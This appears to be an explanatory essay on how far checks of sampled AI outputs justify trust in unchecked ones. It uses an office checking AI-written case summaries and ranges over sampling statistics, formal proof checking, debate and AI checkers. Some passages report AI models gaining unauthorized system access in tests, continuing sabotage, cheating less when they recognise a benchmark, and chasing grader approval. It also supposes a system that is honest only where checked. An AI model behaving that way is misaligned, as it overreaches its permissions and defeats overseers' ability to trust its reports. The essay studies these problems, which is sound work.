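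The study first had to define which crashes to count, because driverless-car companies must report even minor crashes, while people often don't report theirs. Of 736 crashes that various companies had reported with the automation switched on, the study classed only 22 percent as serious enough for a typical driver to report. The office must likewise define what counts as an error before it can calculate an error rate. If one reader counts every missing medical report as an error and another counts only those that could have changed a decision, they will get different rates from the same 300 summaries.

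Even a very long record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

### Document review in lawsuits

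American courts already let lawyers rely on software to sort documents that nobody will read in full, with random samples as a check. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to the case. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses those labels to sort the rest. Lawyers then read documents the software has selected and draw a random sample from those it has discarded to estimate what share of them are relevant, which is called the elusion rate.

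In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first American judge to approve computer-assisted document review in a published opinion. The case involved about three million emails, and the plan included a check of 2,399 documents the software marked irrelevant. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of no more than 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and an infinitely large collection would have required only two more documents for the same precision.

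Peck reasoned that the software did not have to find every relevant document, because the rules call for a reasonable search at a proportionate cost and human reviewers miss relevant documents too. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that the law had become settled enough that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. Suppose the software discards a million documents, and a sample of 2,400 contains 24 relevant ones. The elusion rate is about 1 percent, so the discarded pile contains roughly 10,000 relevant documents. That is a tenth of all the relevant documents if the software found 90,000 others, but half if it found only 10,000. Lawyers therefore need to estimate *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. A low error rate could mislead the office about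 medical reports in the same way. If version 5 wrongly omits a medical report from 1 percent of summaries, but only 2 percent of files contain one, it is omitting half of them.

Sampling also does little for someone whose case depends on a single email. If the email is among a million discarded documents, a sample of 2,400 has a 0.24 percent chance of including it. In a lawsuit, though, the other side's lawyers may know from a witness or another document that the email exists, and they can ask the judge to order a further search. Most claimants have no lawyer looking for what version 5 left out, so the office has less reason than a court to expect someone to notice what its sample missed.

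## Whether unchecked outputs resemble the checked ones

A random sample supports conclusions only about the batch it came from. If the head of the office uses October's 300 checks to decide whether officials can rely on November's summaries, she assumes that November's summaries will be like October's. Checking more of October's summaries would not justify that assumption.

Hume raised the general problem. He argued that whenever we learn from experience, we assume that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. We can't prove this by logic, since we can imagine without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing us tomorrow. Nor can we prove it from experience. The future has resembled the past so far, but inferring that it will continue to do so requires the same assumption. Hume thought people draw such inferences out of habit, and philosophers still disagree about what justifies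 them.

This applies to bread as much as to AI, so it is no special reason to doubt AI. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a point that matters more to the office. Call an emerald "grue" if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same record therefore fits the prediction that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Goodman answered that we should generalize with words like "green", which people have long used to make successful predictions. Here we can also rely on a background fact, as Curie did with radium, since nothing we know of would make an emerald's color depend on when someone looks at it.

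### "True" and "true where someone can check"

AI researchers have discussed a version of Goodman's problem as informed oversight, which requires an overseer to know enough about what a system knows to judge its output. One online exchange uses the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose intuitions we trust because proofs have confirmed many of them. The same intuitions also suggest things that nobody can verify. The proofs fit the generalization that the intuitions are true no better than the generalization that they are true only in the cases we can check.

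One participant thought we could still trust the unverified intuitions if the hypothesis "true" started out more probable than "true only in the cases we can check". Another objected that the second hypothesis might then keep a probability of almost 50 percent, which seemed unsafe.

Suppose that before any checks, the head of the office gives version 5 a 60 percent chance of being accurate on everything, a 10 percent chance of being accurate only where her reader can check, and a 30 percent chance of getting 2 percent of everything wrong. Three hundred clean checks nearly eliminate the last possibility, under which they had only a 0.2 percent chance of occurring. They were certain to occur under the other two, whose probabilities rise to about 86 and 14 percent. The checks have made her more confident that version 5 is accurate throughout, but also more confident in the worrying possibility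 that it is accurate only where her reader can check. The odds between these two are still six to one, and even three million clean checks would not change them.

Whether she can tolerate that 14 percent depends partly on how many such risks she takes and partly on what happens in the cases nobody can check. The participant who defended trust replied that a source that is right only where someone checks is probably not catastrophic in itself. The danger is a source that tells the truth to earn our trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its output would not reveal the plan, so the overseer would need to find out what the source knows. That could be much easier than understanding everything inside it. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though it saves the user a lot of work.

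### A perfect payment record

A good record can also help a fraud continue. In a dialogue written for readers interested in AI risk, a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme says that every investor who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 percent of it, and that anyone who expects a different result next time is relying on theory instead of evidence. An epistemologist replies that two theories fit the record. The manager may be investing well, or may be paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Nobody has observed the manager's honesty or dishonesty, so believing in one is no more empirical than believing in the other.

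A fund that earns nothing can pay investors 144 percent of their deposits after two years if deposits grow by at least 20 percent a year, because each year's deposits will then be at least 1.44 times those of two years earlier. Until growth slows, investors can't use the payment record to distinguish this fund from one that really earns 20 percent a year.

Critics of the dialogue called the spokesperson a straw man. They said a real empiricist would look beyond one fund's payments and notice that such returns are very rare and that people who promise them are usually swindlers. This seems right as advice to investors, but as one reader pointed out, the empiricist must still decide whether to compare the fund with its own past or with other funds that made similar offers, and that choice requires some theory.

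Others objected to using the story against AI optimists, since few serious ones argue that AI must be safe because it hasn't destroyed us yet. Another reply was that simple extrapolation works well in some conditions, such as when the sample is random.

The critics are right that the story doesn't show that AI systems are like Ponzi schemes. We have much more experience with financial fraud than with systems that do well on checks and badly elsewhere. But a clean record can mislead the office even if version 5 doesn't intend anything.

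### How checked cases come to differ from the rest

The most ordinary explanation for a misleading record is that people check what is easy to check. Suppose four-fifths of the files are thin and the rest are thick, and version 5 makes errors in 1 percent of its summaries of thin files and 10 percent of its summaries of thick ones. The overall error rate is 2.8 percent, but a reader who checks only thin files will find a rate of about 1 percent.

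She can make a similar mistake with a random sample if she skips the files she can't make out. If she skips 30 of the 300 and finds three errors in the other 270, she may report an error rate of about 1 percent. The true rate in her sample could be anywhere from 1 percent, if all the skipped summaries are right, to 11 percent, if they are all wrong.

Outputs can also be missing from the list that people check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access that the company had overlooked, so no random sample of the original 141,000 could have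 revealed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so the gap in the original scan turned out to be small.

Even a fair sample can go out of date when the work changes. If thick files grow from a fifth of the total to half, the error rate rises from 2.8 to 5.5 percent, even though version 5 is as accurate as before on each kind of file. An office with separate error rates for thin and thick files could calculate this rise in advance, but it could not calculate the effect of a type of claim it had never checked.

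The supplier may also change the system, and a new model can behave quite differently from the same developer's earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage in its tests at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this behavior.

Developers nevertheless draw on experience with old models to judge new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives such experience as one reason to think that its newer models are unlikely to have severe undiscovered misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies their developers did not intend. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The office can assess version 6 more easily, by having it summarize files the reader has already checked. If she kept notes on what those files contain, she could compare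 the new summaries with her notes fairly quickly.

Training can improve the checked part of the work faster than the rest. Suppose 1 percent of summaries contradict themselves, which a grader can see from the summary alone, and another 1 percent leave out something important, which a grader can detect only by reading the file. If the supplier's graders read only the summaries, training might remove nine in ten of the contradictions and none of the omissions. The visible error rate would fall from 1 to 0.1 percent, but the total would fall only from 2 to 1.1 percent. Someone who assumed that half of the errors were still visible would estimate the total at 0.2 percent. "Accurate where people can check" is therefore a less contrived idea than "grue", because such training could actually produce it.

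AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A system can suspect this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the suspicion's effect on behavior matters more than how often it arises.

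There is less evidence about that effect. In an investigation, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

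In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57 and 53 percent. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and the comparison comes from a single task. If the result holds up, evaluators who told Fable 5.2 about the test would underestimate its cheating on that task by a factor of almost five.

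This problem is less serious for the office, as long as version 5 gets the same instructions for every summary and nothing in a file reveals that someone will check it. It is more serious for evaluators who need to know how a system would behave in a dangerous situation, because they usually have to stage the situation, and the system may detect that it is staged.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

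In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July. Nobody could responsibly test this by releasing the models without restrictions and counting the catastrophes that followed, so any argument for it has to extrapolate from cases people have observed to much more dangerous ones they have not.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models with its intentions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"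 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

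METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt about detection in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the tests are more sensitive. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the tests detect the tendency nine times in ten when it is present, but only to about 7 percent if they detect it three times in ten.

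METR's conclusion depends on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims are. A more capable successor might not be. Anthropic might therefore be unable to rely on this part of the argument for its next model, even if it trained and tested that model in exactly the same way.

Developers could depend less on such inferences if they could catch bad behavior during real use. Many now have another AI model monitor a system's actions and written reasoning. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

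### Choosing the sample after the work is done

The office can avoid several of these problems by choosing its sample at random after version 5 has finished the batch. It would first store all 100,000 summaries so that nobody could alter them, then have a random number generator pick 300. Version 5 could not summarize those 300 more carefully than the rest, because nobody would have chosen them until it had finished. The reader could not favor thin files, and the supplier could not repair the summaries chosen for checking.

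This also avoids much of Hume's problem. The head would draw a conclusion about summaries that already exist, rather than predict November's summaries from October's. Whatever pattern the errors follow, most possible samples of 300 have an error rate close to that of the whole batch. She would still depend on the random number generator and her reader, but not on version 5 behaving the same way next month.

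The drawback is that she would have to sample every batch, and do so before officials used the summaries if she wanted to prevent harm. Her reader needs a month for 300 checks, and officials can't wait that long. If the office released the summaries daily, the reader could check only 15 of about 5,000 each working day. Even if those 15 had no errors, the error rate for the day could be as high as about 18 percent. She could get a more useful figure by combining checks from many days, but she would again be assuming that today's summaries resemble last week's.

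So random sampling can deal with a large volume of output, at least after the fact, but it does not help with output that is too difficult to judge. Suppose 5 percent of the files involve medical questions that no one in the office can judge. A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. If the reader finds no errors in the other 285, the rule of three puts the error rate for files she can judge below about 1.1 percent. But the medical files could all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

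More checks would barely reduce this figure. If the office checked all 95,000 summaries that somebody could judge and found every one correct, the overall error rate could still be 5 percent, because the rest might all be wrong. Random selection rules out a system that is accurate only on the summaries that get checked, since the selection is unpredictable, but the system could still be accurate only on the summaries that people are able to judge.

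### Judging what nobody can check yet

Some questions that are too hard to judge today will be easy to settle later. The office may have nobody who can evaluate version 5's estimate that a claimant with a rare illness has a 90 percent chance of returning to work within a year, but a year later anyone can find out whether he did. If version 5 gives that estimate for 200 claimants and 160 of them return within the year, that is 20 fewer than the estimate implies. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in 10,000 times, so the office would have good evidence that the estimates were too optimistic.

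Waiting for events works only for claims that events can settle, and nothing that happens next year will show whether a summary described an old medical report fairly. The office's decisions can also affect the outcome. A claimant who loses his benefits, for example, may go back to work because he needs the money. And by the time the results arrive, the supplier may have replaced version 5. The Ponzi scheme also shows that confirmed predictions can mislead, since its investors were promised 144 percent in two years and got it.

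The office could also test whether accuracy on easy items carries over to hard ones by asking medical specialists to settle some files that its reader can't judge, then comparing version 5's accuracy on those files with its accuracy on easier ones. Suppose it is right on 99 percent of the files that take ten minutes to check, 97 percent of those that take half an hour, and 91 percent of those that need a specialist. If the office had assumed that the 99 percent would carry over, it would expect three errors in 300 of the specialists' files, but there would be 27. Magnus noticed a similar drop in 2023, when ChatGPT explained a well-known topic correctly and failed on an obscure one.

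An experiment like this has to reproduce the conditions that prompt the worry. If the worry is that training improves only what graders can judge, researchers should train a system with feedback on easy items alone and have specialists score its work on hard ones. If the system had already learned from specialists' feedback, it might do well on the hard items for that reason, and its score would not show how it performs where nobody can give feedback.

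The office might try to extend the trend to files that even specialists can't judge, but it would face Goodman's problem again. In the example, the error rate is 1 percent at the lowest level of difficulty, 3 percent at the next, and 9 percent at the third. If the rate keeps tripling, the next figure is 27 percent. But a quadratic curve also fits the three figures exactly, and it gives 19 percent.

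Even if version 5 were as accurate on the specialists' files as on the easy ones, this would be evidence only about questions that specialists can settle. A system that became unreliable on questions just too hard for specialists would have produced the same result.

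## Whether machines can do the checking

Mathematicians have begun to accept proofs that no specialist has read, because a computer has checked every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was a four-page announcement but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it.

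A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, lets you write "B" once you have "A" and "if A, then B". Checking whether a step obeys the rules takes no insight, so a fairly small program can do it. In Lean, this program is called the kernel, and Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass it. Nobody needs to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any step that breaks a rule.

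Mathematicians turned to such programs partly because human review had failed. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and could report only that they were 99 percent certain it was right. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal version took about 20 years of human work and was 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

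### What people still have to examine

Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

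Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the result that readers care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems had code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily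 assume that it did.

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof that comes with the code may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its proof in ordinary language. The theorem still holds if the Lean statement is correct and the kernel works, but a mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it.

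The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything the proof claims to establish. The hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of it well over a year before the proof, so nobody could have chosen the wording to suit the proof.

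People also have to look at the axioms, since anyone can "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The people who develop Lean and its library certified the proof one day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for their confidence:

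- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

One of those checkers, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check a 17-million-line proof on a large computer in Sutherland's test, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. That is less time than the office's reader needs for one summary.

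Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and began a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof from November 25. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that version in about five weeks.

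### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof was invalid, but two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda, accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

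Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a skeptical blog post, compares independent checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when your own car does. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had relied on a false proof in those cases, but they show that a second checker can help if it is built differently from the first.

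Lean's developers have since proved that some checkers work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so the developers also translated it into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

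Claude wrote con-leche and the proof about it, under close human supervision. It also helped Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks. No one has to take Claude's word for the result, because Chris Bailey's nanoda also accepted the proof, and anyone with a big enough computer can download the file and repeat the test.

So the question "Who checked the checker?" has an answer here, though it raises further questions. Someone who doubts the 17 million lines can look at the much smaller program that checked them, then at the proof that the program works, and then at the set theory behind that proof, which mathematicians have used for over a century. Each step leads to something people understand better, so the regress does little harm.

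### The dispute over the four-color theorem

Philosophers first argued about unreadable proofs after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that mathematicians had always been able to *survey* a proof, meaning read it through and check it themselves, but nobody had surveyed this one. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on a kind of experiment, in which people ran a machine and read its output, and that mathematics had therefore become partly empirical.

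Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians, among them a genius called Simon. Simon proves many important results, then begins to justify some claims just by giving his word, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" had the same form. We have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but our reasons come from engineering and experience.

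Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is only a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, the computer changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what they check for. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new. Anyone who does a long calculation by hand assumes she hasn't made a mistake, and her evidence for that is empirical too. Burge's comparison of the printout with memory supports a similar conclusion.

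I find Detlefsen and Luker's reply the most useful because it turns the dispute into a question of which method makes fewer mistakes. As the Kepler referees showed, careful people don't always do better than machines. Formal proof has also weakened the comparison with Simon, who offers only his word. Since Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of the four-color theorem in 2005, a doubter can have another program check every step. A statement by version 5 that a claimant stopped work in March is much more like Simon's word than like a proof checked in Lean.

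### Why checking can be cheap

Checking an answer can cost far less than finding it. Suppose a machine multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product *C*. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker way to check the answer. Pick a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, and see whether

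$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

This takes about three million multiplications. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of going undetected, and the check has used about 6 percent as many multiplications as the original calculation.

A checker can even confirm something that is beyond their own abilities. Suppose a colorblind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same color, the friend can only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right less than once in a million tries.

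Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea in the 1980s as *interactive proofs*, in which a limited checker asks random questions of a more powerful prover who may be dishonest. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that the method works for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including problems that might take it an extremely long time. In principle, then, a checker can handle difficult problems as well as large volumes of output, as long as the problems are exactly defined.

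In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed that anyone can rewrite a formal proof as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a longer version that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails such a test at least half the time, however long it is. After twenty tests, the chance of accepting a false statement is less than one in a million.

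This works because the new form spreads errors out. For example, a writer can replace ten numbers with a longer list by finding the one polynomial curve of degree nine or less that passes through them and recording its height at 1,000 places. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than nine points, so changing one of the ten numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 heights. Someone who compared the two versions at one random place would have a 99 percent chance of seeing a difference. A checkable proof uses codes like this, along with tests that the writer has followed the format.

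A mistake in ordinary prose stays in one place, so a long report with a couple of false claims can easily pass a partial check. Nobody can rewrite the report to spread its errors out, because that would require an exact rule for when a claim is correct. The office might write such a rule for a leaving date in a fixed box on a typed form, but it has none for whether a summary leaves out anything important.

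### Debate

*Debate* is an attempt to get some of the same benefit without an exact rule. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, partly by analogy with interactive proofs. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner. A system that lies risks losing if its opponent can show the judge where the lie is.

In the office, one system could produce arguments for a summary of a 500-page file while another produced arguments against it. If one objection was that the summary left out a medical report on page 340, the reader would only have to look at that page. This could help with omissions, which are hard to notice from the summary alone. If this method cut the average check from half an hour to three minutes, the reader could check 3,000 summaries a month, which is still only 3 percent of the total.

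Debate works only if it is easier to win an argument for the truth than for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested this with 100 grade-school math problems. The judge was a weak AI model, gpt-4o-mini. The models arguing before the judge were stronger, and some had a calculator. The researchers measured how much more the judge believed a system that argued for the right answer than one that argued for the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a judge that always believed a mostly truthful system would score well without overseeing anything.

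Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate gave the truth a bigger advantage than any other method they tried, and that the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Letting the judge question a single adviser worked worse than having the judge answer alone. However, the false arguments came from models told to argue for a wrong answer, and the problems were simple. The researchers call the experiment small and warn that such methods may work only where the right answer is available.

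### Judges who expect the system to be right

Human judges have expectations of their own. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a system was usually but not always right, as the office's reader knows about version 5. In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75 percent of those questions right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and then all the participants discussed the question with the model.

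Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If an undetected error does much more harm than an unnecessary doubt, the office might still accept more doubts about correct summaries to catch more of the wrong ones.

The second study tested a form of AI-assisted review, in which a person checks a piece of work with an AI system's help and then decides. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, and half also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks for confirmation can often find some, like the physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's mistaken answer.

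Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment, in which people working with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about the questions they found harder, so the conversation may not have misled them. But much of the original success could have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't.

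The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from 2023, and current systems are right far more often. That makes it safer for a judge to agree with them by default, but it doesn't help the judge notice the remaining errors.

### Judging research proposals

An AI system could also do the judging instead of people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, whose value nobody can look up or calculate. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores if they wished. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was better. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

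The model's 60 percent score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the test had only 92 pairs, so the model may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Small differences among these scores mean little, since a model that only guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. Still, there is no sign that newer models have caught up with the researchers.

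TASTE measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs to see which turned out better, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could get a low score. I doubt this explains results so close to chance, because even a model with better judgment should agree with experts on the clear cases.

Models do much better when there is a result to measure. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research tasks in which they designed experiments, saw the results and tried again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time that the experts' experiments had needed. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if AI systems learn good judgment mainly where it can be scored.

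### Who checks an AI checker?

Suppose the office has a second AI system compare all 100,000 summaries with their files. Version 5 gets 2 percent wrong, which is 2,000 summaries. If the checker catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct ones, it flags 1,800 bad summaries and 980 good ones. About 0.2 percent of the summaries it passes are wrong, a tenfold improvement. The office then has 2,780 flagged summaries, about nine times as many as its reader can check.

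The improvement is much smaller if the two systems share errors. Suppose half of version 5's errors come from something that also misleads the checker, such as dates in the form "03/04". The checker then catches none of those 1,000 errors and 900 of the other 1,000, so about 1.1 percent of the summaries it passes are wrong. Lean's developers faced the same problem when lean4lean inherited the kernel's bug. They could find and correct the faulty rule, but the office's checker may be as hard to understand as version 5.

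The reader's 300 checks are still useful, but the office should now use more of them on summaries that the checker has passed. If 1.1 percent of those were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 3 percent of the time. Finding no errors would therefore be fairly good evidence that the systems don't share half of their errors. But the rule of three would only put the error rate below about 1 percent, so even if the checker had reduced errors tenfold, the office could not show that the rate was as low as 0.2 percent.

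If the supplier used the checker to train version 5, training could leave in place the errors that the checker misses, as it could with human graders who read only the summaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, even if the user wanted something else. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits what we might expect from training against an imperfect judge.

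The office could also test the checker with planted errors, as it could its reader and its officials. Planting them takes little work, since anyone who changes a date in a summary the reader has already verified knows the new date is wrong. But the test would measure only how well the checker detects mistakes that people thought to plant. For example, the office won't think to plant a misread "03/04" if nobody there has noticed that version 5 makes that mistake.
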